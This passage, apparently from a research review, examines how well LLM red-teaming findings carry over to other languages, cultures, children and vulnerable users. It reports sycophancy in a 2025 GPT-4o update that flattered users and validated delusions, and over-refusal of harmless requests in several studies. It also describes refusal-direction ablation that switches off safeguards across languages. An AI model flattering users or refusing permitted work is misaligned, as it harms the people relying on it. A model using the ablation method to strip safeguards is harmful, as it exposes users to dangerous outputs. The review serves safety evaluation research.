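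Both Llama models complied less often in Spanish than in American English, although translation studies have often found weaker safeguards outside English. For the larger model the gap was 27 points, too large to be chance, and it also appeared with two simpler ways of writing the requests. The gap may have little to do with language, because the Spanish requests were not translations of the English ones. They came from different fact-checkers and concerned different stories, which the models may have been more likely to refuse.

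Cuevas and colleagues raise the possibility that the rates were similar elsewhere because these models, which date from 2024, had few defences against disinformation. A model that complies with nearly every request will comply at similar rates for every population. But when the researchers reworded the requests and asked for a headline instead of a tweet, Llama 3.1 8B, the best defended of the four, complied with over 70% of the Hindi requests, a far higher rate than in the other groups. Weaknesses may therefore carry over best from badly defended models, and less well as developers strengthen the safeguards.

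In both countries, the models refused requests about public health most often, but their other refusals differed. In the United States these tended to involve wars and possible defamation, and in India they tended to involve conflict between Hindus and Muslims. An American tester would have predicted GPT-4o's overall refusal rate in India, but not which Indian stories it would refuse to write.

The rates for GPT-4o may be somewhat too high, because the same model had already agreed to write the requests. The rates were fairly stable when Llama wrote the requests. The team also checked 200 answers by hand. Agreement between the human reviewers and the automated judge, where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 for the American sample and 0.65 for the Indian one. The Indian score was lower mainly because one reviewer was much stricter than the others.

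A test that finds no failures is a less reliable guide to other populations. Neuwinger and colleagues sent 200 harmful English requests to Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, and none succeeded. Translated variants succeeded 13.7% of the time on average. Some of this increase may come from details that changed in the variants, but a developer who relied on the English result would still have badly underestimated the risk. For Llama-3.3-70B, the developer would have overestimated it, since requests succeeded 13.0% of the time in English and 5.3% in translation.

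### Shared internal parts

Experiments on the internal workings of models help to explain why some weaknesses spread across languages. Aziz and colleagues found that small models rely on a particular direction in their internal computations to refuse harmful requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, had earlier tested whether different languages share such a direction. They calculated it from English prompts alone, then removed it while the models were answering 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. If x is the list of numbers a model computes at some point, and r is the refusal direction with a length of 1, the edited list is

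x′ = x − (r · x) r

Subtracting the part of x that points along r, the direction calculated from English prompts, sharply raised compliance in every language in which the models had been refusing reliably. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, usually pushing compliance to around 90% or more. An attacker who can edit an open model's weights and learns to switch off its refusals in English can therefore also switch them off in Thai.

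The models had very weak safeguards to begin with in only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on one model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Compliance in Belarusian started at about 25%. Removing the English direction raised it to 99%, and adding the direction, which should make a model refuse more, lowered it to 1%. Adding the direction helped much less in Bashkir, where compliance fell from 88% to 41%, and in Tajik, where it fell from 92% to 43%.

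Ivanova also calculated directions from the new languages. Because the model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, she measured how much of the remaining gap each removal closed:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the compliance rate, so Δ is 1 if the model ends up complying with everything and 0 if nothing changes. Removing the Belarusian direction worked well on most languages, but removing the Bashkir one only raised compliance in English from 5% to 6%. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably work on any language. This goes slightly too far, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%, a Δ of 0.63. She also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, and Dahir's Somali results suggest that many such answers could have been incoherent. Still, her results show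 that languages share the refusal mechanism to different degrees, and that those with the weakest safeguards share it least.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the average shift from harmless to harmful prompts in English, r_en, and in each African language, r_ℓ, and calculated how much of the English shift remained:

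retained share = 100 × (r_ℓ · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

Harmful prompts in languages such as Twi pushed models towards refusal much less than harmful English prompts did. The shift was below 10% of the English one in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and for translated prompts it was negative in six. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to local life produced almost the same shift as plain translations, which suggests that the language reduced the shift much more than the local setting did.

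Oppong and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found that a model's internal harmfulness score could usually tell harmful from harmless prompts even in low-resource languages. A small shift may be enough to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, which would reconcile some of the results, but the negative shares are hard to explain this way. The two teams used different models, and Aziz's team averaged its direction over ten languages while Oppong's used English alone. Oppong's team also measured only internal signals, not how often the models refused.

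Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, identified a small group of neurons, under 0.3% of the total, that supported refusals both in English and in another language. Switching these neurons off raised attack success in less well-resourced languages from 18.1% to 27.6% for one model and from 34.3% to 40.7% for another. Switching off random neurons hardly changed it. Models also tended to be safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English. Most attacks still failed without the shared neurons, so they can only be part of the mechanism.

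A model's ability to detect harm may also transfer between languages better than its tendency to refuse. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) draws this conclusion, which fits Aziz's results. It reports that, in Llama and Qwen models, the internal features for harmless prompts depended more on the language than the features for harmful prompts did.

### Repairs that carry over

Developers usually repair a failure by training the model on examples of better answers. A little calculus explains when this should help speakers of another language. Let L_A and L_B be the model's errors on safety examples in languages A and B, and let g_A and g_B be their gradients, which give the direction in which each error grows fastest as the weights change. A small training step of size η on language A moves the weights against g_A, and so changes the error in language B by about

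ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

If the gradients for A and B point in similar directions, training in A also reduces the error in B. If they are unrelated, training in A has no effect on B, and if they conflict, it increases the error in B. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) develops this idea for the parts of a model that support safety in both languages, and concludes that how closely the gradients agree there determines how much safety transfers.

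*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* describes a direct test on two Llama models whose refusals had been removed. The researchers retrained the models on pairs of good and bad answers, then attacked them in 12 European languages. Training in English alone cut the average attack success rate from 59% to 2.5% for the smaller model and from 68% to 5.1% for the larger one. But the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, compared with 0.05% of the English ones. Training in all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian and Slovak rates to 1.5% and 0.7%, although it used 12 times as many examples.

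Repairs carried over much better from some languages than from others. After the smaller model was trained only on English, 6% of attacks in Latvian succeeded, but after it was trained only on Latvian, 35% of attacks in English succeeded. Results tended to be similar for related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

A real repair may be harder than this experiment suggests, because the models had learned to refuse in many languages before their refusals were removed. The English training may have restored that behavior instead of teaching it for the first time. English-only training also made the smaller model less likely to answer in the user's language, with a drop of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Some of those users would have received safe answers they couldn't read.

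More varied training may carry over more widely. Neuwinger and colleagues trained small open models on examples in 44 languages and found that safety improved almost as much in languages they had left out. The improvement sometimes came with over-refusal. For Olmo-3-7B, average attack success fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

### Local and global harms in the Aya study

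In an earlier study, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) examined whether repairs carry over between kinds of harm as well as between languages. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts for the Aya red-teaming dataset and label each one as global or local. People anywhere recognise a global harm, such as a request for a method of suicide, while understanding a local harm requires knowledge of the culture or its history. One Filipino prompt asked why the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the education system has left out, should not be educated. About a third of the prompts were local, though the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

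The researchers used a language model to produce more prompts like these, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages. They measured the improvement as a relative reduction:

reduction = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

A fall in harmful answers from 36% to 8% is a relative reduction of about 78%, but a drop of only 28 percentage points. The table shows results for the best overall training method tested. The original model's rates are calculated from the reported reductions.

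| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to global prompts | Harmful answers to local prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 36% | about 26% |
| Global only | 12.2% (reduction 66.2%) | 10.7% (reduction 59.3%) |
| Local only | 8.0% (reduction 77.8%) | 7.6% (reduction 71.1%) |
| Both | 12.9% (reduction 64.3%) | 10.6% (reduction 59.7%) |

Training on local harms reduced global harms by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. Training on global harms reduced local harms by less, 59.3%. Perhaps a prompt about the Badjao teaches a model something general about contempt for minorities, while a prompt about suicide teaches it nothing about the Badjao. Oddly, though, local examples alone worked better than both kinds together. With a simpler training method, the advantage of local examples shrank to about five points on global harms and two on local ones. The evidence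 that training on one kind of harm reduces the other is therefore much stronger than the evidence that local examples are better.

After training on both kinds of example, harmful answers in French fell by about a third overall, but harmful answers to the local prompts became more common. The researchers could not explain why.

GPT-4 judged the answers, and it rated far fewer of them harmful than people did. In a sample that native speakers also rated, GPT-4 found 31% of the original model's answers harmful and the speakers found 57%. After training, the figures were 14% and 31%. The harm rate therefore fell by about 53% according to GPT-4 and 46% according to the speakers, so the improvement was real but probably smaller than the main results suggest. Aakanksha and colleagues add that GPT-4 may be particularly unreliable on local harms. The training examples were also developed from prompts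 by the same speakers who wrote the test, so the study provides little evidence about whether a repair would work for a population that had contributed nothing.

### Repairs that leave gaps

Developers can try to make a model forget dangerous information, which researchers call unlearning, instead of training it to refuse. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) reports tests with eight starting languages. In every case, some of the information the model could no longer give in the starting language was still available in languages left out of the training. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script, and reports that unlearning in one left the information accessible through many others. A developer who checked only in English might wrongly believe the information was gone.

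Fixes for stereotypes may carry over better. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning stereotypes in one language often reduced them in others, though the effect depended on how close the languages were. Stereotyping in Japanese fell almost regardless of the source language. But the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text, so part of this reduction may have come from damage to its Japanese.

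Damage to a model's safeguards can spread too. Dan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Poppi and others in which training on a small set of toxic examples in one language undermined safety in other languages. Dan and colleagues also cite a study in which teaching a model a new low-resource language weakened its refusals, even though the training material contained nothing harmful. A company that adapts its chatbot for one market should therefore test it again in its other markets.

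### Which findings travel furthest

A red-teaming finding consists of a request, the model's answer, and a judgement that the answer is harmful. It should carry over to another population if people there would make a similar request, get a similar answer and judge it the same way. The table ranks harms on this basis, starting with those whose findings should carry over best.

| Harm | What carries over | What is local | Evidence |
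|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and malicious code | The danger, since chemistry and code work the same everywhere | Wording and targets | Mostly reasoning; *ROK-FORTRESS* shows that the risk score varies with language and setting |
| Privacy violations | Methods, since people use similar apps | Names and some platforms | Some data: results varied least in Choi's four countries |
| Fraud and other everyday crime | The basic scheme | Laws, banks and public offices | Mostly reasoning; Choi's results for illegal activities were mixed |
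| Disinformation | The willingness to write it | Nearly all the stories | Direct data from Cuevas and colleagues |
| Hate and stereotypes | A general willingness to insult groups | Targets, slurs and history | Data on local differences from Choi's study and the Singapore exercise; Aya data on repairs |
| Offence against customs or religion | Possibly very little | The request and the judgement | Data on disagreement between annotators, but none on whether findings transfer |

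No study has measured all six rows on the same scale, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. The Aya study slightly supports the general direction. Training on both global and local examples reduced global harms slightly more than local ones, but this result concerns repairs rather than the weaknesses themselves, and unreliable judging of local harms could explain the gap.

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, tried to compare types of harm by translating 280 prompts into five Indian languages. Half used deliberate attack techniques and half described realistic harmful situations. They report that attack success rose sharply for the deliberate attacks and more moderately for the realistic prompts. But the realistic prompts contributed very little to the measured rates and mostly drew confused or irrelevant answers, so the comparison can't settle the order.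 *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) may provide better evidence about the last rows of the table. It defines 25 types of harm for each country based on local institutions, platforms and laws, and separately tests sensitivity to local customs.

Techniques for getting past safeguards don't fit this order, because attackers can use the same technique for many kinds of harm. Removing the refusal direction works across many languages, while the carefully worded tricks in *ROK-FORTRESS* seem to have become less effective when translated.

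Repairs may also carry over in a different order from the weaknesses themselves. A dangerous recipe is at the top of the table because it is equally dangerous everywhere, but the unlearning studies suggest that information removed in one language often survives in another. Stereotypes are near the bottom, yet reducing them in one language often helped in others. A developer who finds a weapons recipe through English testing has good reason to worry about every population, but has to check the repair separately in each language.

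## When the new users are younger or more vulnerable

Two people can ask the same question in the same language and need different answers. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) gives the example of how long a person can go without eating. A factual answer satisfies most people's curiosity, but it could encourage someone with anorexia to fast for longer. A red team of healthy adults might ask this question, get the factual answer and reasonably record it as harmless.

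The chance of harm from an input x therefore depends on who sends it. Let u stand for the facts about a person that affect safety, such as age, illness or debt. Let h(x, u) be the chance that the system's answer to x harms such a person, and let P_g(u | x) be the share of such people among the members of group g who send x. The average for the group is

h_g(x) = Σ P_g(u | x) h(x, u)

where the sum runs over all kinds of person. Suppose an answer about fasting harms 1% of the healthy people who ask for it and 60% of those with an eating disorder. If 1% of the testers who ask have an eating disorder, the answer harms 1.6% of them. If 20% of the target users who ask have one, it harms 12.8%. The prompt, the answer and the norms are the same, but the failure rate is eight times as high. This counts as concept shift, because the same input has a different label, even though nobody disagrees about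 what harm is. Raters from the target population would miss it too, unless they knew who had asked.

An attack success rate leaves out these failures because the user is seeking help rather than attacking the model, much like the ordinary users the Singapore experts imitated. The harm can also build up over a conversation in which no single reply looks alarming. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its safeguards many messages later. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests AI counselling over several turns and reports failures that single prompts often miss.

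### Scoring the same answers for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety score depends on knowing who the user is. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of 48 questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

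The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", on both health and finance for all three models. For medium-vulnerability users, the score fell by about a point on health and hardly changed on finance. For low-vulnerability users, it stayed the same or rose slightly, which suggests that the judge did not become stricter merely because it had more information.

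The professionals invented these clients with the risks of bad advice in mind, so the experiment can't show how often people like them ask these questions. No human experts checked the judge's scores, and Kempermann and colleagues warn that the exact size of the drop depends on their judge and scale.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same scoring method to real conversations, with a different model as judge. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation, such as a chronic illness or a family problem. The judge scored these conversations with and without that information. The table shows the share that scored 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk.

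| Country | Conversations | High-risk without user's history | High-risk with user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

In every country, about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk once the judge knew the user's history, while only 6–10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. Random errors by the judge would also change some ratings, but they could hardly produce such a lopsided result.

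Advice on fitness and lifestyle changed most. The share of these conversations that were high-risk rose from 28–38%, depending on the country, without the user's history to 55–68% with it. Heavy lifting is good exercise for many people but dangerous for someone recovering from surgery. A red team that chooses topics by how dangerous they sound would probably spend little time on exercise plans.

These percentages describe paid volunteers who had told ChatGPT about their health and whose conversations were already riskier than average. The scores measure a judge's opinion of the risk, since the researchers did not know what happened to the users. ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it answered, so a high-risk score doesn't always mean that it failed to use information it had.

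### Whether telling the model is enough

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether responses improve when users describe their circumstances in the prompt, by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings. Professionals ranked them by relevance to safety, and 100 regular users of AI models per topic ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user.

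The users' and professionals' rankings gave similar results because they largely agreed. On health, an average of 4.5 of the users' top five facts were also in the professionals' top five. This is encouraging, but people may share less in practice than they predict, and some don't know the most important fact, such as someone with an eating disorder who thinks of it as a diet.

In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) sent three open models 97 real questions from an eating disorder forum, both alone and with 16 short biographies that varied the user's race, gender and body mass index. Most of the biographies also mentioned an eating disorder. On a scale of 0 to 100, adding a biography raised the average safety score by 6–8 points, and explicitly mentioning an eating disorder raised it by 10–14. But Qwen was still less safe with a biography than the other two models were without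 one.

The added context also helped some people more than others. Answers to users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than answers to users with a high BMI for two of the models, and 25 points higher for Qwen. The models seem to associate eating disorders with thin people, so a heavier person who discloses the same illness may get less protection. Differences by gender and race were mostly below five points. An automated judge produced all the scores. Compared with a clinician's ratings of a sample of answers to questions without biographies, the judge underestimated the risk in 18% of cases and overestimated it in 7%, so the models may be less safe than their scores indicate.

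When In and colleagues gave 18 older models a full description of the user, the models refused only 18.6% of the requests that would be dangerous for that person. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of requests that were harmless for the person asking. Refusal is a crude measure here. Some of the profiles were of people with criminal records, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot should refuse to tell someone once convicted of arson how to light a fire. A warning or a different suggestion may often protect a vulnerable user better than a refusal, which leaves the person with no advice.

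### Tests built for children

Some child-safety tests reuse prompts that adults wrote to attack models. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and Afroogh, 2025) selected 200 prompts for two age groups from existing red-teaming collections. These prompts can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but children also ask innocent questions that need careful answers, such as how babies are made.

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions for ages 7 to 11, drawing on online posts by parents, teachers and childcare workers. They tested 13 models in three conditions. The first gave no sign that the user was a child, the second used wording that suggested it, and the third stated the child's age range. An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for safety, emotional support and suitability for the age group, among other things.

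When nothing indicated that the user was a child, the models averaged between 2.7 and 3.3. Childlike wording raised scores by 0.9 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.7. The low scores without these signs are partly unavoidable, since a model has no way to tell that an ordinary question comes from a child. They are still a realistic estimate of what a child would receive, because the researchers found that many children's questions contain no obvious clue to their age.

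KORA, a project that measures child safety in AI, found a similar effect. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that all the models improved, by 26 points on average, when the testers told them the child's age. The models can evidently treat children differently, but by default they answer as if the user were an adult.

Arif and colleagues had another model play a child who asked five questions in a row. Telling the models the child's age improved their answers but did not significantly slow the decline in quality during the conversation. The answers got worse mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, rather than more harmful content. Measured by attack success rate, those refusals would count as safe.

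A model can also be good at stopping people who want to hurt children but worse at talking to children. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with 500 prompts. Some imitated adults or other children who wanted help with grooming, spying or blackmail, and others imitated children who were lonely, ill or attached to a chatbot. Thirty parents and a clinical psychologist rated a sample of the answers, and the researchers adjusted a panel of automated judges to match their ratings.

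Claude Fable 5 had the lowest overall failure rate of the seven models, at 2.3%, and almost never failed in several categories involving a bad actor. But it failed on 26% of the prompts in which a child wanted to use it as a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependency. A developer who tested only for malicious use would have missed most of this weakness. The category figures are imprecise, since 2.3% of 500 prompts is fewer than 12 failures. Among the other models, GPT-5.4 failed often when adults sought help to exploit children, while Grok 4.1 was especially weak on attachment and mental health.

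Children also use products that nobody designed for them. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* (2026) reports that the AI answers in Google Search repeatedly missed signs that a child was in crisis. Schools and parents can't turn those answers off.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed.

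| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation and personality, among others | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and some questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing | OpenAI's own experts talked to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | A small number of real users tried the new version | They seemed to like it |

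None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the experts' unease against the users' approval, and it sided with the users, which it later called a mistake.

Accounts differ on how clearly the experts identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management reportedly released it anyway because users in the A/B test returned more often. If this account is right, internal testing caught the problem before release.

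The A/B test drew its participants from ChatGPT's own users, so they were close to the target population. The test failed because it measured the wrong thing. Someone whose delusion a chatbot encourages may enjoy the conversation, give it a thumbs-up and come back the next day. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict in tests for young people, where models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age appropriateness (correlation −0.48).

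A small test can also include too few vulnerable people to affect an average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 people, but a test with 10,000 participants would include about one of them.

OpenAI did not say how many people the update harmed, and the update can't have been the only cause of the trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. By May 2026, OpenAI was announcing safety updates to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

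### Simulated users

A developer should not ask a suicidal person or a lonely 10-year-old to try to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Distress rose even among the screened adults in Kim's study of *jibangdae* stereotypes. Testing with simulated users avoids this problem, and a developer can run thousands of these conversations before anyone vulnerable uses the product.

In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI played children and teenagers in 1,144 conversations with 11 popular apps, and 47% of the conversations received a failing grade. Ten of the apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without warning the child about sharing them. Real children may talk differently from the simulated ones, but these apps still failed to warn a user who appeared to be a child.

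The two studies that scored answers in light of the user's context also partly support simulating users. Kempermann's team used invented clients and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used real people, but both found that answers looked less safe once the judge knew the user's circumstances. The invented clients therefore led to the right general conclusion, although they could not show how often the problem occurs.

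Simulated conversations are less convincing in detail. Human annotators judged only 70 of 100 questions from Arif's simulated child clearly childlike, found minor problems in 26, and rejected four. The researchers had disabled the simulator's refusals because a model with normal safeguards sometimes declines to play a child in a dangerous situation. Wang and colleagues tried simulated users in pilot tests of their eating disorder questions, but the simulators steered the conversations away from the original question, so the team used single questions instead. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) describes a more careful approach of checking simulated children against records of real children's speech. This comparison can show that they sound like children, but not that they would react to a chatbot as children do.

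Direct comparisons of simulated users with real people have mostly involved adults doing everyday tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. A developer who had used such simulators to rate the April 2025 update might have received the same misleading approval that the A/B test gave.

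*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated shoppers made an AI agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They also exposed different failures from the ones people encountered, and were least accurate at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Simulators may be even less accurate for children and people in crisis, whose conversations developers have fewer opportunities to study.

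## What deployers need to know about their users, and how to find out

A company needs to know who its future users will be before it can simulate them or recruit testers who resemble them. This is often hardest for the deployer, the organisation that offers a system to the public, because it may have bought the model from another company and never learned who tested it. The table lists what a deployer should find out about a new target population, the error each item prevents, and where to ask before launch.

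| What to learn | Error it prevents | Where to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, dialects, scripts and mixtures | Testing formal Malay when people type Malay and English in the same sentence | Local forums, customer service staff |
| Common requests | Spending the test on crime and insults when most people want advice | Staff of similar services, a small trial |
| Likely provocations and organised hostile groups | Dismissing an attack as rare until a group spreads it | Forums where people share tricks |
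| Local targets of prejudice | Testing for racism and missing caste or region | Workshops with local experts |
| Law | Passing advice that is illegal locally, or failing advice that is legal | Local lawyers |
| Norms of acceptable speech | Applying a foreign standard that is too lax or too strict | Annotators from several local groups |
| Vulnerable users | Passing an answer that is safe for most adults but dangerous for some | Clinicians, teachers, charities |
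| Platform | Testing typed questions when users can upload photos or post answers publicly | The product's own designers |

Deployers can easily underestimate how much language varies. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, a spokesperson for the Singaporean agency IMDA warns that safeguards that look robust in English can "quietly fail" when users change language or script or use regional slang. A census isn't enough to determine which languages to test, because a Malaysian who speaks Malay at home may write to a chatbot in English, or in both languages at once.

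Differences in law and manners can lead to mistakes by testers as well as models. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking weed were harmful, because his home country's law differed from the law where he did his research. Another pointed out that "that's a good question" is a normal reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. A chatbot that says it in Korean does no harm, but a correct translation can still break a local norm.

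Hostile users are hard to study before launch, but some discuss their methods in public. One interviewed practitioner noticed people in an online community explaining how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and his team collected their posts to study how ordinary users attack such systems. A deployer could do the same with local forums where people already share tricks for other chatbots. The posts would give the deployer realistic attacks, but not an estimate of how many people will use them.

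### Records of real use

Once a product is running, its conversation logs are the best evidence of what people ask. They include the conversations nobody complained about, so a random sample can show both the mix of requests and how often the system fails. Deployers can rarely read them all. A practitioner who ran red-teaming competitions told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that one had produced more than two million interactions, far too many to pay people to read.

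Logs also contain things that users would not want a stranger to see. A company can reduce this problem with privacy-preserving summaries. A program writes a short description of each conversation, without names or other identifying details, and groups similar descriptions. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. This is a good way to learn about common requests, but the minimum size hides rare ones. Suppose the program hides any group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is about a certain illness. Staff would see that subject in a country with ten million conversations a month, but not in one with 100,000. Small markets and minority languages would be the least visible.

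Whoever analyses the logs also has to decide on categories of risk. One interviewed practitioner fixed 22 before collecting any conversations, while another grouped the conversations first and arrived at six. Fixed categories make countries easier to compare but can miss an unexpected harm. Categories drawn from the data can include that harm but depend more on the analyst's judgement.

Complaints are easier to collect and show what users consider a failure. But they leave out people who don't realise an answer was wrong, which is a serious gap for medical advice.

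None of these records exists before the first launch in a new country. A deployer can look for substitutes, such as questions to a local telephone helpline or conversations with people from that country who already use the foreign version of the product. But callers may ask different things from people typing in private, and people who sought out a foreign product probably speak better English than later customers will. Even researchers with a wider choice of data seldom start from real use. Of the 22 practitioners in the interviews, only four had built test collections from people's interactions with models, and some of those interactions came from organised challenges.

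### Whom practitioners consult

A team without records could ask people who know the target population. All 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a computer science background, and none reported working with experts from outside the field specifically on red-teaming language models. A few had worked with other specialists on different projects, including biologists on drug discovery, and some thought outside help would be useful. One said that only a professional could assess whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate, and that scholars in the humanities and social sciences were more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists.

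The interviews can't show how large AI companies work, because 15 of the participants were PhD students and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. OpenAI, by contrast, had recruited specialists in law, education and other fields for GPT-4. But the researchers chose participants whose datasets or papers were widely used, so the participants' habits affect many other teams. One practitioner built a dataset about stigmas by asking people for examples and reading earlier papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A deployer in Malaysia who reused that dataset would be relying on those American judgments, perhaps without knowing it.

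*Organization Matters*, based on interviews with 17 people who do red-teaming or related work in China, describes a similar problem inside organisations. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, and organisations lacked red-teaming that started from users' needs. The participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience. People this new to the work may struggle to persuade a manager to pay for user research, although that is a guess about the cause.

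### A testing procedure

A deployer entering a new country could combine old results with new local evidence as follows:

1. Sort the old findings. Successful attacks are worth repairing for everyone, but a failure rate carries over only where the new users send similar inputs and share the testers' norms.
2. Define the risks with local experts.
3. Run a pilot with local testers and annotators, and keep every conversation, including the harmless ones.
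4. Estimate how much of the expected use the old tests never covered, and how often the system fails there.
5. Release the system in stages, starting with a small share of users.
6. Monitor real conversations, with a threshold for stopping that the company sets in advance.

Singapore's 2024 exercise is a well-documented model for working with local people. IMDA divides the method into four stages: risk definition, challenge design, annotation and analysis. It published its instructions for testers and annotators so that organisations elsewhere could adapt them.

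The testers began defining risks before they travelled to Singapore. In two online workshops, they contributed at least ten examples of prejudice in English and their own languages, discussed them, and voted on priorities. The Malaysian experts mentioned tension between Muslims and Christians, the lower social status of Indian Muslims, and a belief that Malays are laid-back. A deployer can turn such examples into tests for its own product. For a health assistant, the deployer might check whether the model's advice implies that a patient with a Malay name is too lazy to exercise.

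But the vote also kept sexual orientation out of the challenge's main categories, even though Indonesian experts described a prejudice that associates gay and transgender people with AIDS and immorality. A health assistant that absorbed this prejudice could do serious harm. A deployer should therefore keep a minority's serious concerns on the list even if most local experts rank other subjects higher.

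In the design stage, the organisers decided to give teams bonus points for covering at least four of the five categories of bias, for finding several examples in one category, and for using varied approaches. Each country received three of the four models under code names, so that a model's reputation would not influence the testers. The organisers favoured single prompts because these are easier to turn into automated tests. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a deployer worried about emotional dependence or self-harm should allow much longer conversations.

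Annotators then had half a day of training on difficult cases, especially those on the border between fact and prejudice. Some answers were impossible to judge without local knowledge. A Thai tester gave a model a false, insulting definition of an idiom about an old chicken and a mother snakehead fish, and the model repeated it. According to IMDA, Thais often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. An annotator who didn't know the idiom would probably have accepted the answer.

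Annotators marked only 17 of the 2,209 flagged answers as disputed. This is weak evidence that local people agreed, because each country had one appointed annotator for its own language. A deployer that wants to measure disagreement needs several annotators, chosen from the groups whose views it expects to differ.

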